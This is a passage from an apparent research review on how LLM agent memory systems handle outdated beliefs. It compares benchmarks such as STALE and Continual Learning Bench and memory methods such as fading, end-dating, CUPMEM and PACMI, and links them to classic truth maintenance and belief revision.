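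Recognizing a conflict can be harder than planning for it. GPT-5.4 gave a suitable plan in 17% of the propagated conflicts but recognized the conflict in only 9%. A model may suggest a taxi because the history mentions the injury recently, without recognizing that the belief about cycling is out of date.

The scores for false premises probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A question that assumes the user rides every day comes after the broken leg, and the user may have recovered. A model that accepts the premise is relying on the latest information, which is often sensible. But the colleague who asks the sales agent about cents may have missed the engineer's message. In both cases, the safest reply would mention the conflict and ask about it. Some scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a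 boot during a dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there, although the user could be on vacation.

A smaller Gemini model graded the answers. Its verdicts matched human verdicts 95.8% of the time, so grading errors can't explain most of the gaps in the table.

In Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B, Chao and colleagues also measured attention, which determines how strongly one part of a text influences the processing of another. Attention from the later conversation to the earlier one was weak, so the models probably didn't reconcile the two while reading. If a model chooses between the versions only when a question arrives, it could easily choose differently when the question is worded differently. Correct answers tended to come with relatively more attention from the question to the newer conversation, but this correlation comes from small samples, with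 at most 20 cases in each group, and doesn't establish the cause.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint, reports later scores for the propagated conflicts. In its modified task, one agent leaves a team, its teammates change the shared plans, and the agent returns with its old memories. Across the three kinds of question, the best existing method tested averaged 70.3% with Gemini 3 Flash, 30.0% with Qwen3.5-122B and 26.9% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The preprint's own method raised these scores to 88.8%, 52.3% and 54.4%, respectively. The scores aren't comparable with those in the table, but here too the choice of model made a very large difference.

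### Found but not used

Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with five existing external memory systems, which are meant to keep track of a user. Only LightMem improved on the model alone, scoring 17.8% overall compared with 8.7%. The other four scored between 5.1% and 8.3%. The comparison favors the plain model, though, because it was always given the two conversations that mattered. The full history was too long for its context, so the researchers cut unrelated conversations. The memory systems had to find the two relevant ones themselves.

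LightMem's records show where it failed. It retrieved 20 entries for each question, and Chao and colleagues checked whether the new evidence was among them and whether the answer was right. Multiplying their percentages gives the following breakdown:

| Kind of question | New evidence not retrieved | Retrieved, but the answer failed | Retrieved, and the answer succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 22.5% | 43.5% | 34.0% |
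| False premise | 22.5% | 76.7% | 0.8% |
| Action | 32.2% | 53.3% | 14.5% |

For all three kinds, the system more often had the new evidence in its context and still failed than missed it in the search. A better search could fix at most the search misses in the first column, and probably fewer, since the system would still fail in many of those cases after finding the evidence.

The order of the search results didn't help. For recognition questions, the old remark came first 88.2% of the time and the new one 5.2%. A search by similarity should produce this order, because "Does the user still commute by bicycle?" resembles a remark about cycling much more than a remark about a leg. For action questions, which mention neither, the old remark came first only 25.5% of the time, but the system still failed in most cases.

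The system had an earlier chance to avoid the problem. When the new conversation arrived, LightMem looked up related entries, and in 60.5% of cases the old remark was among the top three. It judged that only 3.3% of these old entries needed an update. Together, the two figures mean that it found and flagged the outdated entry in about one scenario in 50. In the rest, the old and new entries stayed in memory side by side, with nothing to indicate which was current. (CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers that settles such conflicts when new evidence arrives, raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score to 68.0%.)

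### One outdated sentence

The old entry may not have caused LightMem's wrong answers, since the model might have done just as badly with any extra text in its context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from October, tested this by swapping a single sentence.

They used a list of numbered facts in which later statements replace earlier ones. For example, the list first gives Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and later gives Thomas Kyd. In the prompt, they told the model to rely only on the list, even where it contradicts ordinary knowledge, and to treat higher numbers as newer, so the correct answer is Thomas Kyd.

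For each of 74 questions, the researchers prepared two sets of four statements and used the same prompt with both. One set contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other set was the same, except that the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones.

| | Newest statement and three unrelated ones | Outdated statement in place of one unrelated one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
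| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 87.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B gave 41 wrong answers and Qwen3-14B gave nine. In all 50, the model chose the outdated value, although it could answer the same question correctly when the outdated sentence was absent.

Most of the outdated statements are true in the real world. Beaumarchais did write the play, for example. The models may therefore have chosen the old statement because it matched their training. Training wasn't enough on its own to change the answer, since both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the list mentioned only him. But the outdated sentence and the training may have reinforced each other, and Poikarayil and colleagues say that their results don't isolate the effect of being out of date. Reversing the order of the statements, or using invented people, would separate that effect from the effect of training. A model wouldn't have learned the unit of a company's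 prices in training, so the sales agent might do better than Qwen2.5-7B did here, though it might not.

A second test suggests that retrieving more text can lower accuracy. A keyword search selected statements from the full list, and the researchers raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 tokens to 512. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%, although the search had found the newest statement for every question at both limits. On a longer list, its accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. Both experiments covered only these two fairly small models from the same family, and the researchers had developed their prompt on the 74 questions.

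### When the newest statement wins

The numbered facts come from MemoryAgentBench, which Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduce in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, a peer-reviewed ICLR paper. To test "selective forgetting", one of the four abilities it covers, they built lists of 6,000 to 262,000 tokens in which many of the true statements are each followed by a false one. Single-hop questions need one fact, while multi-hop questions, such as where a person's spouse died, need several in a row.

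On the longest list, GPT-5-mini did best, with 78% on single-hop questions and 28% on multi-hop ones. GPT-4o scored 60% and 5%. The memory systems, most of which used GPT-4o-mini, scored between 7% and 54% on single-hop questions and no more than 7% on multi-hop ones. The task is much easier when the list is short. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of the multi-hop questions correctly on the 6,000-token list, but only 14% on the 32,000-token list.

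Newer results suggest that "selective forgetting" overstates what this task tests. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a program that uses no language model. It groups the statements by subject and relation, keeps the one with the highest number in each group, and looks up the answer. Over all 800 questions it scored 80.25%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 74.1%. On the longest list it scored 88% on single-hop questions and 36% on multi-hop questions, both higher than GPT-5-mini's scores.

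The program can do this because the statements follow about three dozen sentence patterns, which the researchers wrote into it by hand after studying the shortest list. It would be useless on the conversations in *STALE*. In the numbered lists, two statements about the same fact are easy to match, and it is obvious which is newer, but the engineer's message about invoices and the old note about cents have hardly a word in common.

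Pakhomov and Nijkamp also found 67 questions whose official answers appear to depend on facts the list has overwritten. For example, the list first gives the capital of India as New Delhi and later as Grosseto. Under the benchmark's rule, a system should answer "Grosseto", but the official answer is "New Delhi". On the longest list, 34 of the 100 multi-hop questions have this problem, so a system that followed the rule perfectly would score about 66%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.4% of the 67 questions right, compared with 84.7% of those the program solved.

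On the longest list, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only four of the 36 multi-hop questions that the program solved. It was therefore very poor at tracking changes through a long list, even where the official answers are sound.

In other cases, the search fails before forgetting becomes an issue. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a method that filters out old facts but at first made multi-hop answers worse. With GPT-4o-mini, the step that extracts relevant facts found both needed groups for only 34 of 100 questions, so for the rest, the filter couldn't choose the right version of every fact because some never reached it.

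When facts are easy to match, it is hard to improve on simply overwriting the old value. Zhou and colleagues report that, on single-hop questions about the shortest list, TEPA, the system that withdraws records after conflicting evidence, and a store that overwrites old values both scored 89.0%. A store that kept every version scored 58.3%. *StateFuse* (2026) compares four ways of storing conflicting facts on 282 questions from the benchmark, and all four scored 97.5%. However, some methods still perform differently on this task. A system in *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) raised a Kimi model to 59% on the fact lists, compared with 41% and 45% for two other memory systems.

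Memory software may not apply even this simple rule. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a check that keeps only the oldest remaining record about each subject and measures how often it is correct. If the software has been replacing outdated records, the oldest one left will often be the current one. One release scored 0.7%, the same as a store that never replaces anything. Another scored 14.0% or 35.3%, depending on the setup. Adding a layer of ordinary code with no language model improved the two releases by 18.0 and 36.7 points.

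### Why a test needs both halves

A system could do well on all of these tests by quickly discarding anything old, and this may not show up in its accuracy. In another test by Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, the returning agent's memories were still valid in half of the cases and stale in the other half. With Qwen3.5-122B, a policy that emptied the agent's memory on its return had the highest accuracy, 96.4%, even though it discarded the valid memories along with the stale ones. Apparently the agent could answer most of the questions without its old memories, so losing them had almost no effect on its accuracy.

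*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes judging memory by whether what an agent has learned from experience survives delays and interference, can be revised when the world changes, and carries over to tasks other than the ones it remembers. A test also has to rule out other explanations for an improvement, such as a longer context or more computing time.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to a test of this kind. It has six sequences of related tasks, including fixing bugs in a codebase, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against opponents with fixed habits. Each sequence has a hidden structure that the agent can discover as it works but couldn't know from training.

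One of the sequences is very close to the sales example. The agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose column names are abbreviated and unexplained. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for the other two product groups. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. If $n$ is the number it runs, the reward for a correct answer is

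$$r = 1 - \frac{n}{15}$$

and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that remembers which table and unit to use can answer with fewer queries.

After question 20, the researchers migrate the database. They put updated electronics prices in a new column but leave the old column in place. They split the dates of some reviews into year and month columns, and blank out 30% of the original dates. They also rename a table and delete some of its rows. An agent that repeats an old price query will get a normal-looking number and no error message, much like the sales agent that divides dollars by 100. Always switching to the newest column isn't safe either, because a new column for verified purchases has values in only 70% of its rows.

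### Measuring what memory adds

A capable model can earn a high reward without learning anything along the way. To separate the two, Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The difference is the gain:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward on question $t$. If an agent needs three queries with its memory and nine without, its rewards are $1 - 3/15 = 0.8$ and $1 - 9/15 = 0.4$, so its gain is 0.4.

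To compare different tasks, they divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible average reward, which is 1 for the database task. In the example, the agent could have gained 0.6 and did gain 0.4, so its normalized gain is about 67%. For a real case, take Claude Code, a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Over the 40 database questions it averaged 0.551 with its experience and 0.205 without. Its normalized gain was

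$$\frac{0.551 - 0.205}{1 - 0.205} \approx 43.6\%$$

The gain is negative if the agent would have done better without its memory. In the poker task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it kept a notepad, and 317 when it played every hand without one. Stale beliefs can lower the gain in the same way, because the fresh version of the system never used the database before the migration and so has no outdated beliefs about it.

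### Full context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a model and a method. "Full context" means that the whole history of the task stays in the context. With a notepad, the model writes notes for itself, and Mem0 and ACE are memory systems. These nine include the best and the worst by normalized gain:

| Method | Model | Normalized gain, all six tasks | Total reward on the database task (maximum 40) | Cost of one run |
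|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 15.0 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 22.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | 17.2 | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 13.9 | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | 15.7 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 11.0 | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | 7.9 | $62.8 |
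| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | 12.4 | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 11.6 | $15.2 |

The best system achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for ACE, which also cost the most, and for the notepad. It doesn't support it for Mem0, whose gain with GPT-5.4 was practically the same as that of full context, at the same cost.

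On the database task, where stored facts go out of date, Claude Code clearly outperformed full context with the same model. Mem0 also scored higher than full context with GPT-5.4, though that difference could be chance. These totals combine questions from before and after the migration, so they don't show which systems handled the change best. However, Asawa and colleagues report that the models often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

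Gemini 3.1 Pro scored best on *STALE* but had the lowest gain of the 12 systems tested here. Noticing that a user has moved house may have little to do with learning a database and then relearning part of it.

The sequences are also short, with at most 120 tasks, so most of the history fits in the context. An agent that works for a year would have to leave most of its history out of the context.

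The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 appeared on the site's other leaderboards but not this one. The overall scores differ from those in the paper, but the detailed results for the radio-monitoring task are the same, so the method of averaging has probably changed. Full context and Claude Code, both with Claude Sonnet 4.6, are tied for the highest gain at 24.1%. The notepad with GPT-5.4 has a gain of 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper, so small differences in rank mean little.

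### Can one score separate keeping from correcting?

Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into stability and plasticity. They divide a sequence into blocks wherever the conditions change, for instance at the migration. The gain on the first task of each block counts as stability, because the system has only its earlier experience to draw on. The gain on all later tasks counts as plasticity, because by then the system has had feedback under the new conditions. With $f$ for the share of tasks that open a block, the stability part is

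$$\hat{g}_{\text{stab}} = f \cdot \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{with}}_{\text{first}} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}_{\text{first}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{without}}}$$

The plasticity part has the same form for the remaining tasks, and the two add up to the total.

By this measure, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most stable learning, while full context and Claude Code had the most plastic learning. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so nearly all their gains came from repeated tasks under the same conditions.

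The sizes of the two parts need care. In the database task, only questions 1 and 21 open a block, and an agent can't gain anything on question 1 because it has no experience yet. Suppose that an agent averages 0.2 without memory and gains 0.4 on every question after the first, including the one right after the migration. Its stability is then

$$\frac{2}{40} \cdot \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 1.25\%$$

where 0.2 is the average of 0 and 0.4. Its plasticity is 47.5%. This agent lost nothing at the migration, but almost all of its gain counts as plasticity. The stability figure can be useful for comparing systems on the same task, but it rests on very few questions.

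The split also doesn't separate keeping good knowledge from correcting bad knowledge. If the agent learns the name of the electronics table at question 3 and still uses it correctly at question 30, after a migration, it has retained knowledge, but the benefit counts as plasticity. To measure the two directly, a test would have to score questions whose answers depend on unchanged facts separately from those whose answers depend on changed ones.

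Two of the failures that Asawa and colleagues describe show why the distinction matters. In the sales task, an agent received only one overall score for each set of 75 predictions. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast about 228 sales a year for the next five years. When the next score was 0.936, it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. The agent could not tell from an overall score whether its bed frame forecast was too high or too low, so it had replaced one unsupported belief with another.

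In the medical task, the agent made the opposite mistake and ignored old evidence that was still good. It estimated survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of studies that each measured only some of the relevant variables. At the fifteenth study, it dismissed 28 groups because their variables were missing from the current data, although it had seen those variables in earlier studies. It submitted the same three numbers for all 28 groups.

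Part of the problem may lie in how models use memory, which training may improve. *SCLATE* (2026) compares ten combinations of agent software and memory across ten models and seven benchmarks. Added memory systems did not reliably outperform the software's built-in memory, and models differed widely in how they used the same setup. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, while it worked with these memory systems. Its accuracy on a benchmark not used in training rose by up to 11.8 percentage points, and it wrote richer records.

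## How can a stale belief be retired from external memory?

Suppose the sales agent learns in week 22 that the orders table has stored prices in dollars since week 20. Its memory still contains "prices are in cents", the division by 100, and anything else it worked out from the old unit. If the system only adds the line "prices are in dollars", a model that sees both lines may follow the old one. The system therefore has to let the old line fade, delete it, give it an end date, always prefer the newest version, or have a language model decide what to do.

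### Letting records fade

Fading doesn't require anyone to notice a contradiction. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give each record a strength between 0 and 1 that shrinks with age:

$$v(t) = v(0)\, e^{-\lambda t^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the record's age in days, and $\lambda$ is a decay rate that is lower for important records. The system judges importance by how well a record matches recent topics, how often the agent uses it and how new it is. Important records go into a long-term layer, where $\beta$ is 0.8, and the rest go into a short-term layer, where $\beta$ is 1.2. At the base rate of $\lambda = 0.1$, a record loses half its strength in about 11 days in the long-term layer and 5 days in the short-term layer. After 30 days, it has 22% of its strength left in the long-term layer and 0.3% in the short-term layer. Using a record strengthens it again. The system deletes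 records that become too weak or go unused for too long.

In a 30-day simulation, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as user preferences, using 55% of the storage, while Mem0 retained 78.4% using all of it. Fading removes passing details, but like other scoring based on use, it also strengthens false beliefs the agent reads often and loses routines it seldom needs. *ElephantBroker* (2026) scores recency by when a record was last used, so old facts in regular use don't lose rank because of their age. This protects the list of people who receive the report, but it also protects stale beliefs such as the wrong unit.

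FadeMem has an extra rule for contradictions. A language model compares each new record with similar old ones, and if two contradict each other, the system multiplies the old one's strength by

$$e^{-\rho \,\min(d/W,\;1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of days between the two records, $W$ is a fixed number of days, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. A belief from long ago gets the full penalty, but a correction that arrives an hour after a mistake hardly weakens the mistake at all. In a test with 4,075 planted conflicts, the model chose the right treatment for 66.2% of the contradictions.

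Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, tested a similar score on a memory of 27,021 linked items. The score combined how recently and how often the system had used an item, how many links it had, and its age. Removing the lowest-scoring items shrank the memory by 9.8%. The share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The pruning saved some space with little loss of accuracy, but it wasn't designed to find false beliefs. It might even protect them, because items with many links score higher, and a belief about the unit of prices would have many links.

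### Deleting and overwriting

In a system that deletes, a language model compares each new fact with the stored ones and decides whether to add, update or delete a record, or do nothing. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* describes Mem0 this way. An old line that no longer exists can't mislead anyone. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* recommends something related to developers who build agents: structured fields with clear precedence between long-term and session values, and updates to beliefs instead of a growing pile of facts. (It is advice for developers, not an account of how ChatGPT handles memories.)

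Overwriting destroys the history, though. In *PACMI*, an October preprint, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of handling outdated memories, including having a language model rewrite them in place. This method found every record that new evidence had directly replaced, but it correctly answered only 42% of questions about the past. A plain search through untouched records answered all of them correctly. The sales agent would have the same problem if someone asked it to recalculate week 12 from the backup. A wrong deletion is also hard to undo, since nothing remains to show what the record contained.

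*The Field Guide to AI Memory*, from the vendor MemoryPlugin, suggests that Mem0 has moved toward appending everything and resolving conflicts during the search. It warns that if the search is weak, the stale fact comes back. This is a second-hand account of another company's product, so it is weak evidence of what Mem0 does now.

### Giving a fact an end date

A system can also keep the old line and record when it stopped being true. Zep, a company that makes memory software for agents, stores four timestamps with each fact. For "prices are in cents", they could be:

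| Timestamp | What it records | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `created_at` | When Zep stored the fact | Week 1 |
| `valid_at` | When the fact became true | Week 1 |
| `invalid_at` | When the fact stopped being true | Week 20 |
| `expired_at` | When Zep marked it as no longer true | Week 22 |

The last two dates show that the agent relied on a false belief in weeks 20 and 21, so those two reports need correcting and the earlier ones don't. A system that stores only one end date can miss these errors. When a new fact replaces an old one, ElephantBroker ends the old one when it stores the new one. In the example, that would be week 22, which would make the two wrong reports look right.

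Zep's documentation gives the example of a customer named Kendra, who loves her Adidas shoes until they break and then says she prefers Puma. Zep "attempts to invalidate" the old preference and adds the two new facts. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes the same approach in Graphiti, the software that builds Zep's memory. When facts conflict, Graphiti marks the old fact as no longer valid instead of overwriting it. Zep's *graph overview* says that each fact keeps links to the episodes it came from. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer, an invalidated fact also keeps a record of the episodes that invalidated it, so someone can later check whether the change was justified.

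The dates can be wrong. Zep explains in a blog post that a language model extracts them from the text and that they are optional. "From Monday" gives the right date only if the system knows when the engineer wrote it. If the model misses the date, the system may keep treating the old fact as current. A user can also misremember dates and ask about something from "two months ago" that happened three months ago. *SodaMem* (2026) points out that a strict date filter would then exclude the right record. It gives records from the requested period a bonus in the search instead of excluding the others.

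End dates help only if the system notices the change. Chao and colleagues found that Zep scored 6.0% overall on *STALE*, where users imply changes without stating them.

A system can also settle a conflict too soon. In a *MoM* (2026) test, two reports gave different locations for the same object, nothing indicated which was newer or more reliable, and a later check settled the matter. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases and answered 39.3% of the questions correctly after the check. A store that kept the raw reports usually detected the conflict but answered only 57.1% correctly. *MoM*'s method, which marks both reports as contested until evidence arrives, answered 97.9% correctly. Sometimes that evidence never arrives. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicts that their memories can't resolve and finds that they are weakest at asking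 for clarification.

### Preferring the newest version

If every record has a version number or a date, a program can simply choose the newest. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on the numbered fact lists from MemoryAgentBench, in which higher numbers are newer. A keyword search retrieves ten facts, a language model lists those that match the question without choosing among them, and ordinary code picks the one with the highest number. They compared this with a single model call that does everything, and with a version in which the model also makes the final choice. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on questions that need one fact:

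| | Average over four list lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| One call does everything | 67.2% | 61% |
| Model lists the matches, model picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists the matches, code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from listing the matches before picking the newest fact. Once the model had a clean list, it usually picked the newest fact itself, and using code for that step added only two points on average. This differs from the explanation suggested by the title of the paper's first version, *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. However, the single call also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the list. Code still has practical advantages, because it makes the same choice every time and developers can test it separately.

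The method didn't help on LongMemEval, a benchmark of dated chat histories. It answered 26 of 45 questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 29 for the single call. One question it got wrong asked for the previous status, which the newest record doesn't contain.

The newest record may also be wrong. If a colleague remarks in week 25 that the prices are in cents, a rule that always keeps the newest record would replace the engineer's announcement with that remark. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares the strength of the evidence first. It keeps the newer record only if the evidence is equally strong, and uses a language model as a last resort.

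Values that change back to an earlier value cause another problem. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, a rule-based program ordered statements by date but treated a repeated statement as a duplicate. If engineers reversed the migration, this program would merge the new "prices are in cents" with the original note and conclude that prices were still in dollars. The program labeled 81.2% of records correctly, but dropping the records it labeled outdated didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's answers. Perfect labels improved accuracy by about 17 points, so the program probably mislabeled the records that mattered most.

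### A model that judges each old record

CUPMEM, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, uses a language model to settle conflicts when new evidence arrives:

1. The model extracts anything in a new conversation that may have changed the user's situation.
2. The system collects old records that the change might affect. It looks in the same category, in related categories (an injury can affect a commute), and at a few records from the rest of the memory.
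3. The model decides whether to keep each old record, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system uses active records as current facts and stale ones as history. If a value is unknown, the system doesn't fall back on the old one.

If someone who cycles to work breaks a leg and hasn't said how they will get there now, their way of commuting should be labelled "unknown" in memory. A rule that picks the newest version of a belief doesn't help here, because there is no newer version to pick.

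CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the improvement was uneven:

| | Direct conflicts: alone | Direct conflicts: with CUPMEM | Propagated conflicts: alone | Propagated conflicts: with CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 30.0% | 91.0% | 9.5% | 89.0% |
| False premise | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| Action | 11.0% | 32.0% | 1.5% | 43.0% |

Judging records in advance worked very well when a question mentioned the old belief, but much less well when the agent had to act on the change without being reminded of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the second kind of question with no memory system.

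One bad judgment could affect every later answer. CUPMEM also depends on a fixed set of categories for a user's life, which wouldn't cover a fact like the unit of a database column. Chao and colleagues fixed these categories before the evaluation and designed them separately from the benchmark's topics. But they built both the system and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Beliefs that rest on other beliefs

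In week 3, the sales manager asked the agent to flag every order over $500. The table stored cents, so the agent saved this as "flag every amount above 50,000". After the migration, the table stores a $600 order as 600, and the agent stops flagging large orders without getting an error message. Correcting the note about the unit doesn't fix this, because the threshold is saved on a separate line that doesn't mention cents.

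Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. Wang and colleagues trace it to Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), which described a program that records the reasons for each conclusion and reconsiders the conclusion when a reason fails. In its simplest form, a reason is a set of beliefs that together support a conclusion. If a belief $b$ has the reasons $J_1, \dots, J_k$, the rule is

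$$b \text{ stands} \iff \text{every belief in at least one } J_i \text{ stands}$$

Observations and instructions stand without further reasons until someone withdraws them. For the sales agent, with invented figures, the rule works like this:

| Belief | Reasons | After the agent withdraws "prices are in cents" |
|---|---|---|
| Flag orders over $500 | The manager's instruction | Stands |
| Flag amounts above 50,000 | The $500 rule *and* prices are in cents | Withdrawn |
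| Week 19's revenue was $84,000 | (1) The stored amounts add up to 8,400,000 *and* prices are in cents; or (2) the payments that reached the bank | Stands because of the bank payments |
| Week 19 was the best week so far | Week 19's revenue *and* the revenue of earlier weeks | Stands if the earlier totals do |

The threshold depends on both of its reasons, so the agent withdraws it if either fails. The agent can then work out a threshold of 500 from the manager's instruction and the new unit. The total for week 19 can stay because it has two independent reasons and one of them still holds.

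The first reason for the total also still holds, because prices were in cents in week 19. Without the bank record, a system that simply crossed out "prices are in cents" would have withdrawn a correct total. If the belief has an end date, the total keeps both of its reasons, and the system still withdraws the threshold because the agent applies it to the live table. A memory therefore benefits from recording both dates and reasons. Another approach, de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986, tracks the assumptions behind each belief so that several contexts can exist side by side. The threshold could then be 50,000 for the backup and 500 for the live table.

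Two beliefs can also support each other. Suppose the agent rereads its threshold of 50,000 and concludes that the prices must be in cents. By the rule above, the threshold and the unit would then justify each other, even after the original evidence was gone. A truth maintenance system must therefore also require every chain of reasons to end in something outside the circle, such as an observation. An agent that treats its own earlier output as fresh evidence breaks this requirement.

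### Giving up as little as possible

These rules determine what follows when a belief is retired, but not which belief to retire. Suppose the agent adds up the stored amounts for week 21 and gets 84,000. It still believes the prices are in cents, so it concludes that revenue was $840, but the bank shows $84,000. The agent has to give up its conclusion, so it must also give up either the sum or the belief that prices are in cents.

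In *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out formal rules for such cases, based on the idea of minimal change: a revision should give up no more than it has to. Their method considers the largest sets of existing beliefs that no longer imply the rejected conclusion. Here there are two:

- keep the sum and everything else, and give up the unit
- keep the unit and everything else, and give up the sum

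Deleting the whole routine would also remove the contradiction, but would discard far more than necessary. The agent can't choose between the two options by logic alone. If it has no preference, it keeps only what they have in common and loses both the sum and the unit. It therefore needs to rank its beliefs by how well supported they are. The ranking is easy here because the agent has just calculated the sum, while its note about the unit is 20 weeks old.

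### Following the consequences through an agent's memory

Wang and colleagues describe PACMI as a truth maintenance system for memories in ordinary language. It stores memories as a network, with links showing which memory supports another and which decisions used it. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with up to six old memories and classifies each relationship, for instance as an update, a contradiction or unrelated. The system then follows the links from any memory that the evidence replaces and gives every memory one of four states:

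| State | Which memories get it | Change in search score for questions about the present |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Those the change doesn't reach | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Those the replaced memory supported | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Decisions that used those memories | −0.10 |
| Superseded | The replaced memory itself | −0.22 |

For the sales agent, PACMI would mark the note about cents as superseded, the threshold as needing verification, and a list of orders flagged with that threshold as historical only. A note that the refunds table is in cents would stay active because, although it resembles the old belief, it doesn't depend on it. PACMI never erases a note's text, so a question about the past can still retrieve it. Before answering, the system also checks whether the question assumes an outdated fact.

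Unlike the older rule, PACMI follows the links from a replaced memory without checking whether the next memory has other support, so it would mark week 19's revenue as needing verification even though the bank confirms it. This is better than withdrawing a correct total, but it creates unnecessary checks. Wang and colleagues' benchmark can't show how often this would happen, because all 100 of its cases use the same chain of three memories and no affected memory has a second source.

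Each case has three questions:

| Method | Current state | False premise | Past state | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by similarity | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Model rewrites old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| Based on CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| Based on A-Mem | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

(The version of CUPMEM in this test doesn't look for indirect effects, which the original does, so its score says little about the original.)

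The benefit of following the links is less certain than it appears in the table. Without this step, PACMI made 11 errors in 300 answers instead of 3, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Without the check for false premises, it made 50 errors, more than the 29 by the method based on A-Mem. Most of PACMI's lead therefore came from the premise check, which adds up to one model call per question. Each case also had only six old memories, and the model nearly always saw the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences without the links. Following links might matter more in a memory with thousands of records.

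Wang and colleagues also gave PACMI the correct links, which an agent in real use wouldn't have, and they leave extracting links from ordinary text to future work. An agent could avoid part of that problem by writing down its reasons when it stores a conclusion, for example "50,000, from the $500 rule and prices in cents".

### Erase it, or stop using it?

*What Should an Agent Forget?*, a September preprint, treats storing a record and using it as separate decisions. Its system, RD-Forget, keeps every observation in an archive. For each question, a language model reads the history, extracts the relevant facts, and files each one under its subject, relation and scope. A newer fact suppresses an older one only if all three match. For example, a new employer replaces the old one but does not replace a fact about where the new employer has its office. The system can still use suppressed facts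 to answer questions about the past.

The researchers switched off parts of the system and tested it with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| | Questions about conversations | Facts that changed during chats | Numbered fact lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 91.9% | 93.6% | 74.0% |
| Outdated facts stay in use | 68.6% | 60.3% | 51.0% |
| Memory built without seeing the question | 77.9% | 82.1% | 56.0% |
| Suppressed facts can't return | 88.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% |

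Suppressing outdated facts made the largest difference. Letting them return helped less, though the tests may contain few questions that need it. In the first two columns, the model graded answers from its own model family. The approach could also require a lot of computation, because the model rereads the stored history for every question. The system's 2,048-token memory limit covers only the facts it finally selects.

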